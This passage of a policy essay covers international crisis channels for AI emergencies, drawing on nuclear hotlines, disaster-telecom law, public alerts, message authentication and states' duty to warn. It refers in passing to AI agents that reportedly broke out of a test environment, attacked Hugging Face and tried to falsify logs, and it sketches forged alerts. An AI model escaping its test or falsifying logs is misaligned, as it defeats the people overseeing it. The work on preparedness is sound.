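In 1995, when there was no such link, Norway told the Russian Foreign Ministry that it was about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the Defence Ministry. Russian radar crews saw an unexplained launch, and for several minutes President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders considered whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe that the Russian centre would have delivered the notice. That is plausible because the centre is in the Defence Ministry, but it can't be verified.

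The link has also stayed open after the end of New START, the treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons and accounted for most of the link's use. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, and it expired in February 2026. Russian officials still say they are committed to launch notifications and nuclear crisis communication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

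### The extension to cyber incidents

The nearest precedent for using an existing hotline for AI incidents is the June 2013 agreement between the United States and Russia on three channels for cyber incidents. According to the White House (2013), the two countries' computer emergency response teams would exchange technical information, their risk reduction centres would carry urgent messages, and senior officials in the White House and the Kremlin would have a direct line. An AI incident could require all three channels, because engineers, duty officers and political leaders have different information to share.

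American news organisations reported that the Obama administration used the centres' link in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. The American centre's figures, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov reproduce, show only 26 cyber notifications between 2017 and 2022, including those exchanged with European partners, compared with nearly 12,900 notifications under New START. AI notifications would probably be just as rare as cyber ones, which is a reason to send them over a line that staff already use often for other purposes. If staff used a separate AI line only four times a year, they could easily forget how it worked.

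### Calls to Beijing

The United States and China have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998 and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries since 2008. The military link is mostly a procedure for arranging a call. One side proposes a time, names the official who will speak and gives a reason, and the other side accepts or refuses. The 48-hour notice rule that Elmgren and Koh describe is for normal times. In a crisis either side may ask for a call without notice, and the other should answer the request within 24 hours. Even if both sides follow the rules, an AI agent could act for a day before the request is answered.

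The table sets out the four silences that American writers cite most often.

| Crisis | What happened | How firm the account is |
|---|---|---|
| 1999: American aircraft bomb China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Jiang Zemin did not take President Bill Clinton's call for several days | Firm on the silence |
| 2001: a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collide near Hainan | Chinese officials did not answer American calls for 12 or 24 hours | Firm on the silence; sources disagree on its length and on which line the Americans used |
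| 2022: Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | The US defence secretary and the top US general could not reach their counterparts | Mostly American accounts; China cancelled other military talks but did not formally suspend the link |
| 2023: an American fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refused the US defence secretary's call | Firm; both governments confirmed it |

The 2001 case needs the most care because accounts of it differ. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered, whereas Pacific Forum (2022) says nobody used that hotline and that China answered no calls for 24 hours. Freeman and McFarland say the Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. Michael Green, a former White House official, told The Christian Science Monitor (*US-China conundrum*) that President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang.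 Several of these accounts could be true if they describe different callers. Together they support the claim that China stayed silent for at least half a day, but they don't establish that it ignored calls on the presidential hotline.

China's refusal in 2023 was deliberate. Its Defence Ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). China did accept a call on the same link in the autumn of 2020, when its commanders feared that the United States was about to attack and General Mark Milley called his counterpart to say that it was not.

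### Whether routine use explains the difference

Kelly and colleagues recommend practice, but practice alone may not be enough to make a hotline work. The Russian link is busy every day, and Russian staff answer it. The military link with China has also had some practice. David Sedney, who negotiated it for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff picked up test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When a call concerned anything sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders, and then nothing happened.

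Practicing with a hotline keeps the equipment and the operator ready, but it doesn't give the operator permission to speak. Freeman and McFarland explain that junior Chinese officials risk accusations of foreign influence if they deal directly with another government, so everyone waits for the top leadership to agree on a position. Many in Beijing also dislike hotlines because they think a reliable line would encourage the United States to take more risks near China. Some Chinese strategists see crises as chances to gain leverage.

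Whether a hotline works probably depends more on what the caller asks for than on how often it is used. A launch notification requires Russia to do little more than read it, whereas an American defence secretary who calls after shooting down a balloon is asking an angry government to talk. China exchanges launch notifications with Russia, so its officials can work with pre-agreed messages. But politics also strongly affects how China uses such channels. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* reports that China has agreed to a naval hotline with Vietnam but has repeatedly avoided using the one it has with the Philippines. In July 2026, China reportedly gave the United States little notice of a submarine missile test.

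An AI incident could easily reverse the roles of the balloon incident. If an American company's AI agents damaged a hospital in Shanghai, Chinese leaders might treat a call from Washington as an attempt to escape the consequences. The new US-China AI channel should therefore be able to work without a conversation. Ruhl suggests a text line that lets the recipient confirm receipt without formally replying. A junior officer could do this without committing the government to anything. The first message should also contain whatever information the hospital needs to defend itself, which would help even if no Chinese official answered.

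### Bringing equipment across a border: the Tampere Convention

A hotline is no help to a country whose networks have failed altogether. It may need satellite terminals and technicians from abroad, and its own laws may keep them out. Customs officers can hold satellite phones at the airport for weeks, and in many countries it is an offence to operate a transmitter without a licence. The Tampere Convention, which governments adopted in Finland in 1998 and which took effect in January 2005, deals with this problem in stages:

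1. The affected state asks another party for help, directly or through the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator, who acts as the convention's operational coordinator. It says what kind of equipment or staff it needs.
2. The other party promptly says whether it will help and on what terms, including who will pay.
3. Nothing enters without the affected state's consent. That state can turn down any part of an offer, and it keeps control of operations on its own territory.
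4. The parties reduce or remove legal barriers. They can recognise each other's equipment approvals and licences, clear equipment in advance, or suspend import and radio rules for a time.
5. As far as its law allows, the affected state protects the helpers from arrest and lawsuits over acts directly connected with their work. It also exempts them from taxes and protects their equipment from seizure.
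6. Either side can end the help by giving written notice.

The convention defines a disaster as a serious disruption of society that poses a significant, widespread threat to life, health, property or the environment, whether caused by nature, accident or human activity. A collapse of mobile networks caused by an AI agent could meet this definition without amendment, and nobody would have to prove that AI was involved.

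However, the convention requires parties to remove barriers only "when possible" and within their national law. About 50 states have joined. The United States signed but has not ratified, and China has done neither. Published examples of a government formally invoking the convention are also hard to find. Relief agencies more often negotiate permission with each country or rely on that country's emergency exemptions. The text may be most useful as a checklist for a telecoms regulator who wants to write such exemptions in advance.

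Relief equipment can also fail for the same reason as the network it replaces. Satellite terminals depend on the operator's ground stations and software, so an intruder in the operator's network could disable every terminal in a shipment. A country preparing for AI emergencies should have some equipment that does not rely on one company's network.

### Priority, shutdowns and false distress signals

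Nearly every state, including the United States and China, accepts the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Article 40 gives absolute priority to messages concerning safety of life and to WHO's most urgent messages about epidemics. Other government messages get priority where practicable, if the sender asks for it. A warning that ambulances are going to the wrong addresses would probably qualify as a safety-of-life message, but a warning that thieves have copied a dangerous model might count only as a government message, unless states agreed to give it the same priority as urgent epidemic messages.

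Telegraph clerks could follow the rule by putting an urgent message on top of the pile, but a modern network carries it ahead of ordinary traffic, such as video, only if the operator has set it up to do so. The United States has a priority service for phone calls, which officials reach with a special number and a PIN. An AI contact point in any country should have a similar service and test it when the network is busy.

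Article 35 of the ITU Constitution lets a state suspend international telecommunications, fully or in part, as long as it immediately notifies the other member states through the ITU's Secretary-General. A government could therefore lawfully cut its foreign links to stop an AI agent from spreading. But it might also cut off warnings it needed, and neighbours that suddenly lost contact with it might suspect a military attack. The notice should therefore give the reason for the suspension and list the lines that will stay open.

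The constitution also covers false alarms. Radio stations must accept distress calls with absolute priority wherever they come from, which makes forging them attractive. Article 47 commits states to preventing false or deceptive distress, urgency, safety and identification signals, and to helping one another find stations that send them. The article plainly covers a cloned voice calling for help on a ship's radio frequency, but probably not a fabricated video of a burning power station on social media, even though the video could do more harm.

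### Alerts to the public

The Common Alerting Protocol is a standard form for public warnings that computers can read. An official fills it in once, and sirens, broadcasters, websites and phone networks can all use the same information. An entry for the ambulance failure might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Actual | Other values mark tests and exercises |
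| Message type | Alert | An "update" or "cancel" can later refer back to it |
| Urgency | Immediate | People should act now |
| Severity | Severe | The threat to life is significant |
| Certainty | Observed | Officials can choose "likely" or "possible" when they know less |
| Area | The affected districts | Phones elsewhere stay quiet |
| Instruction | When you call an ambulance, give a landmark as well as the address | People learn what to do |

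The form does not require a proven cause. Officials can confirm that ambulances are getting lost without saying whether an AI agent is responsible, so they need not delay the advice while the cause is disputed.

Cell broadcast is the quickest way to send such an alert to most phones. A mobile mast transmits it once, and every compatible phone in range shows it, usually with a loud tone. The operator needs no list of numbers, and the message does not queue behind thousands of texts. Visitors from abroad receive it too.

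Since June 2022, EU law has required mobile operators to transmit public warnings to the users concerned in countries that have a public warning system for major emergencies (Article 110 of the European Electronic Communications Code, quoted in Gomez Susaeta, 2026, *Cooperation for crisis management*). Article 110 also lets governments use another channel, such as an app, if it is equally effective. An app is a weaker choice for an AI emergency because people must install it beforehand and it needs a working internet connection. The EU is also introducing warnings from its Galileo satellites, which would reach suitable devices even if the local mobile network had failed.

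Cell broadcast alerts can be forged because ordinary phones do not check who sent them. In 2019 researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder built a fake mobile mast from commercially available radio equipment and sent imitation presidential alerts to phones in a shielded laboratory. They estimated that four of these transmitters could reach 90 per cent of the phones in a stadium of 50,000 people. The attack works only at short range, so it would be hard to deceive a whole country with it. A city could answer a local forgery with sirens, radio bulletins and loudspeaker vans.

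### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

The best-known false alert of recent years was an official message, not a forgery. At 8.07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii received a message saying that a ballistic missile was on its way, that people should seek shelter and that this was not a drill. The correction reached the same phones at 8.45.

The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, traced the mistake to a surprise drill during a shift change. A supervisor played a recording that included the word "exercise" several times but also the sentence "This is not a drill". One officer took it for a real attack, chose the live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt, which did not require a second person's approval.

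The agency knew almost at once that there was no missile. Its staff told the governor, David Ige, by 8.09 and stopped further transmission of the alert a few minutes later, but phones that had already shown it received nothing new. The agency denied the threat on social media at 8.20, and Ige followed at 8.24. He later said he had not known his Twitter password. Staff had no correction ready to send, and consulting federal officials about which kind of message they could use took up much of the remaining time.

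Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 would have passed every technical check, because the right office sent it through the right system. Hawaii afterwards required two people to approve an alert and prepared a cancellation message that staff could send quickly. An AI warning system needs both measures from the start. Officials who draft a template for "AI agents have disrupted the emergency number" should draft one for "the emergency number is working again" at the same time.

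### How a recipient can tell who sent a message

The Cold War systems authenticated messages by having embassies deliver secret keys. For the 1987 link, the keys came on floppy disks of random data. Modern systems can use a digital signature, which needs less secrecy. Each contact point has a pair of keys, a private one that it guards and a public one that anybody may see. Signing works as follows:

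1. The sender's software turns the message into a short fingerprint. If a forger changes "do not disconnect" to "disconnect", the fingerprint changes completely.
2. The software uses the private key and the fingerprint to produce a signature, which travels with the message.
3. The recipient's software makes its own fingerprint of the message and uses the sender's public key to check the signature against it.
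4. If they match, the holder of the private key signed this exact text. If they don't, somebody altered the message or signed it with a different key.

Without the private key, a forger cannot in practice produce a valid signature, even with a good imitation of the sender's style or voice. The recipient has to know in advance that the public key belongs to the other government, because a forger could send a false key with a false warning. Diplomats could hand keys over in person, or a UN directory of contact points could publish them. The directory would suit small countries, which cannot send an envoy to 190 capitals every time a key changes. Governments will also need to replace the keys with types that can resist quantum computers, as Truby advises.

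A valid signature shows that the sender has the signing key, but the key may have been stolen. The recipient can therefore check the message by calling back on a number from a list made before the emergency, never one given in the message. An impostor imitating Rubio's voice can phone a foreign minister, but if the minister's office calls back on the State Department's published number, it reaches the real department.

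If an intruder may control the telephone network as well, the two offices need another route. The 1963 link had radio as its reserve. Anyone can transmit a voice by radio, so each side also needs a sealed list of daily codes, and the sender reads out that day's code. In *When AI becomes an emergency*, Amanda Coleman similarly advises organisations to keep face-to-face and analogue channels. In a small country, sending somebody across town to the embassy may be quickest.

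### A forged alert, check by check

At 2.10 a.m. a duty officer in one of the countries with failing card payments receives an email in the neighbouring country's normal warning format. It says that AI agents have taken over the control software for the power line between the two countries, and asks her to disconnect the line within 20 minutes. A moment later the neighbour's head of cybersecurity, whose voice she knows, phones with the same message. Both messages are false, and disconnecting the line would cause the blackout the attacker wants.

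Which check stops the attack depends on what the attacker has managed to steal.

| What the attacker has | What stops the attack | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The message format and a cloned voice | The digital signature | The attacker does not have the neighbour's private key |
| A signed message from an old exercise | The date, serial number and "exercise" label | The signature is valid, but the message is not new |
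| The neighbour's private key | A call-back | The officer rings the number on her list, and the neighbour's night desk says it sent nothing |
| The private key and control of the phone network | Radio with a code from the sealed list | The codes exist only on paper |
| The ability to falsify the neighbour's logs | None of these checks | The neighbour really sent the warning and believes it |

The first check takes seconds and would stop most forgeries. The last row, a sincere but mistaken warning, is harder to deal with. It is also realistic, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face reportedly tried to falsify logs. Only independent evidence can expose such a warning, and here the officer's own grid engineers can get it by reading the instruments at their end of the line.

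She also has to avoid the opposite mistake of discarding a real warning. A key may have expired, or a colleague abroad may have forgotten to sign, so a failed signature should prompt a call-back and never send the message to a spam folder. While she waits, she can take steps that are easy to undo, such as waking the engineers and preparing to run the line by hand. The protocol could let her pass on a warning after one successful check but require two independent ones before anyone cuts the power. The second check might take several minutes in a real emergency, but the delay is justified when cutting the power could itself cause a disaster.

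### Practising with false messages

The IAEA has begun adding invented rumours to its nuclear drills. On 19 February 2025, 28 countries took part in an exercise simulating an accident at Belgium's Tihange nuclear plant, according to the IAEA's *Countering Nuclear Misinformation and Maintaining Public Trust*. The organisers used a closed social media simulator to spread misleading radiation readings, accusations of a cover-up and false pictures of the emergency zone. In eight hours, the participants published more than 90 press statements and more than 300 posts, and exchanged information with other countries through the agency's notification system.

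The IAEA says that AI can both worsen and help reduce misinformation in an emergency, but it doesn't say whether AI produced the false material in the drill. It also doesn't report how many false claims the teams caught or how long they took, so the drill shows that such training is practical but not that it works. The agency describes a larger exercise in June 2025 that combined an expanded version of the simulator with cyberattacks. That is closer to an AI emergency, in which the people who correct rumours may also lose the use of their computers.

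At an IAEA meeting the same month, the consultant Philip Borremans recommended using AI to monitor public discussion and prepare message templates, according to the Internet Governance Project (2025). This could save time on an ordinary day, but the monitoring tool might be unavailable or compromised during an AI emergency, so staff should also practise without it.

As well as public alerts, these drills need to test messages between governments. The IAEA already runs a simpler exercise that tests whether national contact points answer at any hour and how quickly they respond. An AI version could include a forged warning with a cloned voice and a genuine warning with an expired key, both sent at night. The organisers would check whether the duty officer called back before acting on the forged warning, and whether she called back at all about the genuine one.

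## What legal authority communicators act under

A duty officer who has confirmed that a warning is genuine may still not know whether she is allowed to pass it on. International law may or may not require her government to warn a neighbouring country, and the warning's most useful details may be a company's secrets. Supporters of a protocol disagree about how much of this a treaty must settle. Truby's plan would need at least one new international text, while Elmgren and Koh's voluntary channel could rely on political agreement and national law.

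### The duty to warn in the Corfu Channel case

One duty to warn already exists and does not depend on an AI treaty. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in a channel that sailors regarded as safe, and 45 men died. The IILJ's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016) describes the International Court of Justice's 1949 judgment. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but by 11 votes to 5 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody, although a look-out post had reported the ships two hours before the first explosion.

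The Court based the duty on "elementary considerations of humanity", on the freedom of maritime communication, and on every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Maritime freedom is irrelevant to a hospital, but the other two principles could apply. If American officials knew that agents running on servers in Virginia had broken into a foreign hospital's network, they would struggle to justify waiting two hours to give a warning.

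Proving what a government knew is difficult. The Court accepted circumstantial evidence because a state's exclusive control of its territory can make direct proof impossible. Albania kept a close watch on its waters, and a normal look-out on the coast would have seen anyone laying mines. Few governments watch data centres that closely. Nobody has shown that any American official knew of the Medicare breach before Australia did, so the duty probably never arose for the United States. A cynical government might decide it is safer not to question its companies. Reporting laws make it harder to claim ignorance, because a report on file shows when the government found out.

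The case also limits what a victim state may do on its own. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel against Albania's wishes and cut 22 mines. The International Court of Justice ruled in *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949) that this violated Albanian sovereignty. A government that sent its own hackers to delete agents from foreign servers would face the same objection, although states disagree about how far sovereignty protects computers. The government would do better to ask the host country to delete them.

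### Due diligence and the private developer

Due diligence partly closes the loophole for governments that prefer not to know. It requires a state to make reasonable efforts to learn of and prevent dangers to other countries that arise on its territory. A state that makes these efforts complies even if the harm still happens. According to *Due diligence in international law* (Besson, 2023), the standard varies with factors including the state's knowledge, its capacity, its control over the source, and the severity of the possible harm. By that measure, the United States, which has frontier developers and its own model-testing centre, would have to do more than a small country that only hosts rented servers.

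The state can owe this duty even when a private company creates the danger. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy, and the United States later claimed damages from Britain. Britain argued that it owed only the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) recounts that the arbitrators seemed to prefer a broader American definition and objected that Britain had overlooked its duty to amend inadequate laws. The dispute concerned neutrality in wartime, so it is only an analogy, but it weakens the excuse of a government that blames its silence on the lack of a reporting law. In 1986, after chemicals from a Sandoz warehouse polluted the Rhine, Switzerland acknowledged that it had not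 regulated its pharmaceutical industry diligently enough.

Governments disagree about whether the duty extends to computers. *Cyber Due Diligence in International Law* (2022), from the Oxford research institute ELAC, argues from the Corfu Channel case that states have a duty to prevent cyber acts that violate other states' rights. UN reports on state behaviour in cyberspace list a similar rule among their voluntary norms. In 2021 the United States told the UN that it had not found the state practice needed to show that due diligence was a general legal obligation. The United States, where the most important AI warnings would probably originate, therefore disputes the rule that would require it to look for them.

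*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the precautionary principle and the right to life together oblige states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, even though nobody knows how likely that is. The paper acknowledges that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. Even if its argument is right, a general obligation to regulate would not specify whom an official should call or how soon.

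### Whether software has physical consequences

The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, came closer to an emergency protocol in its 2001 articles. Article 16 requires a state that hosts hazardous activities to prepare contingency plans, where appropriate together with the countries at risk. According to the commentary, the plans should include early warning systems and national points of contact. Under Article 17, the state must notify those countries of an emergency as soon as it learns of one, by the fastest means it has. Article 14 lets it withhold industrial secrets and information vital to national security, but it must still share as much information as it can, such as a general description of the risk and the harm that might follow. After a theft of model weights, the state could describe what the model can do without revealing how the developer trained it.

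These articles are not a treaty, so they bind states only where they reflect customary law, which is well established for preventing environmental damage but less certain for AI. The General Assembly "took note" of the articles, according to a United Nations introduction, and the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them.

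Their scope is also a problem, because Article 1 covers only lawful activities that risk causing significant harm abroad "through their physical consequences". The Commission added this phrase mainly to exclude harm from monetary and social policy, and it would also exclude a market crash caused by trading agents. A blackout in which patients die causes physical harm in the ordinary sense, but the commentary also calls for the activity itself to have a physical quality from which the harm flows. A government could argue that running software has no such quality. The counterargument is that data centres and power stations are physical, and that the agents' commands open real switches.

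An example in the commentary suggests where the line might fall. Stockpiled explosives carry an inherent risk of accident, but stockpiling weapons does not mean that somebody will use them in a war. An AI agent escaping from a test resembles the accident, and a terrorist using a model to help make a pathogen resembles the use of weapons in war. The articles would then cover loss of control better than misuse, although misuse could kill more people.

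International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) reports that Australia, Estonia, France and the United States judge whether a cyber operation is a use of force mainly by its consequences, such as death or physical destruction, rather than by the means used. Use-of-force law is separate from the law discussed here, but a government that counts deaths caused through code when applying it will find it hard to ignore such deaths in this context. Costa Rica holds that the duty to prevent harm covers even non-physical harm caused through information technology.

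The Commission notes that states can name the activities they want to cover in a regional or bilateral agreement, so they don't have to wait for this argument to end. One sentence would be enough, such as "The parties treat the development, testing and operation of frontier models as hazardous activities, including where harm spreads through computer networks."

The articles' treatment of risk fits AI better, because it covers a low probability of disastrous harm. Under the articles, the risk depends on what a properly informed observer knew or should have known at the time. Since the Hugging Face attack, such an observer knows that agents can break out of a test environment. When several countries have jurisdiction over an activity, each must comply, so a developer's government could not leave the warning to the country that hosts the servers.

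### Whose words bind a state

A duty to warn belongs to the state, but a person has to send the message, and some people can commit their country by speaking. Article 7 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) allows heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers to conclude a treaty without showing any authorisation. Anyone else, including a Treasury Secretary such as Bessent, needs a document called "full powers", unless the states concerned have clearly intended to do without it. If an official without authority signs a treaty, the signature has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

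A state can also bind itself without a treaty. In 1974 French leaders said publicly that France would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. In the Nuclear Tests cases, brought by Australia and New Zealand, the International Court of Justice held that these statements were legally binding. The International Law Commission (2006) drew ten Guiding Principles from this and later cases. Under these principles, a public declaration can bind a state if it shows an intention to be bound, comes from somebody with the authority to make it, and is clear and specific. It may be spoken or written, and the state cannot revoke it arbitrarily, especially once others have relied on it. If its scope is in doubt, lawyers read it narrowly.

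Trump's remark in November that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails" is far too vague to bind the United States. If both presidents publicly promised to report every theft of a dangerous model within 24 hours, and made clear that they meant to be bound, each country would probably be legally obliged to do so, even without ratification.

In 2006 the Court observed that ministers with technical portfolios, and even "certain officials", may increasingly bind their state on matters within their field. The case concerned a statement by Rwanda's justice minister, which the Court found too imprecise to bind the country. A protocol should therefore state that duty officers send facts and cannot make commitments. Otherwise, a message such as "we will have those servers off by noon" could start a dispute over whether the country has made a promise.

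### Wording a warning so that it admits no liability

Officials may hesitate to warn because the message could cost their government money later. A state is not normally responsible for what a private company does, although it may be responsible for failing to prevent it. But under the 2001 articles on state responsibility, private conduct becomes the state's own if the state "acknowledges and adopts" it. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for the continuing occupation of the American embassy in Tehran after Iranian leaders had endorsed it. An opposing lawyer would also quote a hurried apology for "our attack on your hospital", although it would be much weaker evidence of adoption.

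The safest notice reports facts, gives their source and leaves legal conclusions out:

> At 02:10 UTC a company based in this country told us it had lost track of AI agents it was testing. The agents may have reached the networks listed below. Blocking the addresses in the annex may stop them. We do not yet know the cause. We send this notice for safety. It does not address responsibility or liability, and our government reserves its position on both.

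With this wording, the duty officer tells the recipient where the agents came from without saying that the state sent them. It also avoids "attack", "breach of duty" and "unauthorised by our government", since the officer cannot know what every intelligence agency has been doing. A denial that the state was involved should come later, from somebody who has checked. The International Law Commission's commentary on Article 17 takes a similar approach to emergency measures, leaving liability claims to be dealt with separately.

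Despite the notice's final sentence, a court could still use the notice to establish when the government knew about the agents. That risk is a poor reason to delay the notice, because Albania lost its case for failing to send a warning. The two governments could strengthen the final sentence by agreeing in advance that neither will treat a notice as an admission.

### Four forms of agreement

Governments can set up a channel through instruments that differ greatly in how long they take and how firmly they bind. The table describes approval as it works in the United States.

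| Form | Speed | Approval needed | Force | Exit | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Often years | Two-thirds of the Senate | Legally binding | Usually after a notice period | The nuclear notification convention, which the US signed in 1986 and ratified in 1988; a party can leave on a year's notice |
| Executive agreement | Can take effect on signature | The president, under existing legal powers | Legally binding | As the text provides | The 1987 agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, in force the day ministers signed it, with 12 months' notice to leave |
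| Memorandum | Weeks or months | Usually the departments concerned | Depends on the wording | At any time, if non-binding | The 2014 US-China memorandum on notifying major military activities, a voluntary measure |
| Joint statement | Days, once the leaders agree | The leaders | Political | At any time, at some political cost | The 2013 US-Russian statement on channels for cyber incidents |

A text can be legally binding whatever its title. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", and the 1963 hotline memorandum was a binding agreement. The drafters of an AI channel should therefore state in writing whether they intend to create a legal obligation. They also need to reconcile the American phrase "SI incidents" with the Chinese "AI incidents". If both texts were equally authentic versions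 of a treaty, the terms would be presumed under the convention to have the same meaning, but a duty officer should not have to rely on that presumption.

A binding agreement can also start quickly, because Article 25 of the convention lets states apply a treaty provisionally before ratification. Two governments could open the channel on the day they sign and seek approval later, as far as their constitutions allow.

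Even non-binding agreements can be subject to oversight at home. Since 2023, American law has required the State Department to report important non-binding instruments to Congress, as well as binding agreements. In the EU, the Council authorises treaty negotiations and concludes the resulting treaties, often with the European Parliament's consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the Commission could not sign a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland without the Council's approval. The Commission's AI Office therefore could not agree a hotline with Beijing on its own.

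A political agreement is enough to open a channel. The 2013 joint statement was not legally binding, but the Obama administration reportedly used the link it set up in 2016, two years after relations with Russia had collapsed over Crimea. A binding duty is valuable when a government would rather stay silent, because officials can tell a reluctant minister that the law requires a warning. It is also more useful than a political agreement to third countries, which have little leverage of their own.

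Orders need a firmer legal basis than warnings. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes could pause a model's development if the risks were unacceptable. A joint statement could not give foreign officials that power over a company.

Even a treaty may not authorize an official to act under national law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using its internal law to excuse breaking a treaty. But in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that some treaty obligations have no direct force in American courts until Congress legislates. A treaty could therefore require the United States to send China a warning that an American official had no domestic authority to send in full.

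### What officials may tell a rival state

Suppose an American agency has a developer's report about AI agents in a Shanghai hospital. The report includes server addresses, a description of how the agents work, users' conversations and an intelligence agency's assessment. Different laws govern each part.

The description may contain trade secrets. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential information without legal authority loses her job and can be imprisoned for up to a year. The developer could normally remove this problem by consenting, so before any emergency the government should get written consent to disclose a fixed list of facts needed to block an agent. A statute authorizing disclosure would be better, because a company could withdraw its consent during the emergency.

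EU law comes closer to providing this authority. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to keep companies' information confidential, but it preserves the officials' rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. They may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under an agreement that adequately protects it. The AI Office could therefore tell China how to block an AI agent more easily than it could give China the developer's full report.

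Users' conversations are more sensitive. Where the US Stored Communications Act covers a provider, the company may give the contents of messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious injury. The act defines a government body as an American one, so the company could use this exception to send the messages to the FBI but not to Beijing. In Europe, even a server address can be personal data if somebody can link it to an individual. The EU has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, so an official sending personal data there would probably rely on an exception for important reasons of public interest. The European Data Protection Board's 2018 guidance treats an international agreement that shares the transfer's objective as a sign that such an interest exists, so a treaty on AI warnings would help officials justify the transfer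 under EU law.

Export controls are less of an obstacle to a warning than they seem, because American and European rules on technology for intrusion software exempt information that people exchange to respond to a cyber incident. The exemption would help a communicator explain how the agents got in, but not share the agents' software or the model's weights, which the hospital doesn't need.

Executive Order 13526, the main US order on classified information, issued in 2009, would govern disclosure of the intelligence assessment. In an emergency involving an imminent threat to life, it lets an agency head or a designated official disclose classified information to people without clearance. The order refers to individuals, so government lawyers should decide now whether that includes a Chinese duty officer. It would be simpler for the agency to write an unclassified version of the assessment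 from the start. The EU generally shares classified information with foreign governments only under a security agreement or a specific decision.

Securities law mostly governs the timing of disclosure. A company listed in the United States must disclose a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, although the attorney general can delay this for national security or public safety. The rule doesn't stop the company from telling the government first. EU law forbids the disclosure of inside information except in the normal exercise of a person's duties, so an official whose written duties include sending warnings is in a better legal position than one who sends them without such a duty. In both places, anyone who knows about the incident must not trade on it.

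China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval, so a Chinese hospital would risk breaking the law if it sent its logs straight to the FBI.

### Powers over AI services and data centres

A recipient may have to do more than pass the warning on, but the main American emergency statutes each cover only part of the problem, and Congress wrote none of them with AI models in mind. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions, but it requires a foreign interest and a threat that comes largely from abroad, so it is a poor fit for an American company's runaway AI agents. The Communications Act gives the president powers over radio stations in a national emergency, and over wired networks only in war or under threat of war. It is doubtful that either power extends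 to data centres. CISA, the federal cyber agency, can order civilian federal agencies, but not private companies, to disconnect a system.

The president could not safely act without clear legal authority either. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without a law from Congress. A court warrant is more promising. In 2021 the FBI obtained one to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of private computers running Microsoft's email software. The FBI might also use a warrant to delete copies of an AI agent, but only in the United States and only where investigators could identify the machines to search.

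Under an EU law written for AI models, the Commission can ask for information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026. They suit a dangerous product better than an agent that is already spreading, because the procedure does not require action within hours and withdrawing a model from sale does not delete copies on other people's servers. It is also unclear how far the powers apply to a prototype that the developer never put on the market.

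For data centres, the NIS2 directive is more useful because it lets national authorities give large cloud and data centre companies binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident. An authority could use this power to make a provider isolate the servers running the agents, if national law provides a fast enough procedure.

Chatham House proposes that governments prepare contingency powers that take effect automatically when an agreed trigger is met. These would allow officials to request data quickly, restrict services temporarily and activate international channels, subject to limits set by the courts and strict transparency. Automatic activation would save time, but a false report could start a shutdown. A safer version would immediately activate the power to demand data but require a named official to approve any restriction and a court to review it within days.

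The contact list should also show who can use each power. Under NIS2, the authority responsible for a cloud or data centre company is usually the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. If that country is Ireland, a German officer who wants to isolate servers in Frankfurt may have to call a colleague in Dublin.

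## Red lines: what the protocol forbids, and who may talk to an AI system that has escaped control

An officer with the power to send a warning or isolate a server also needs a short list of things she must never do. Most people who write about "red lines" for AI mean things that AI systems and their users must never do. The two lists overlap very little, and a government could accept one without the other.

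### Limits on AI itself

The best-known demand for limits on AI came during the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) announced a campaign for governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed the call, including Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton.

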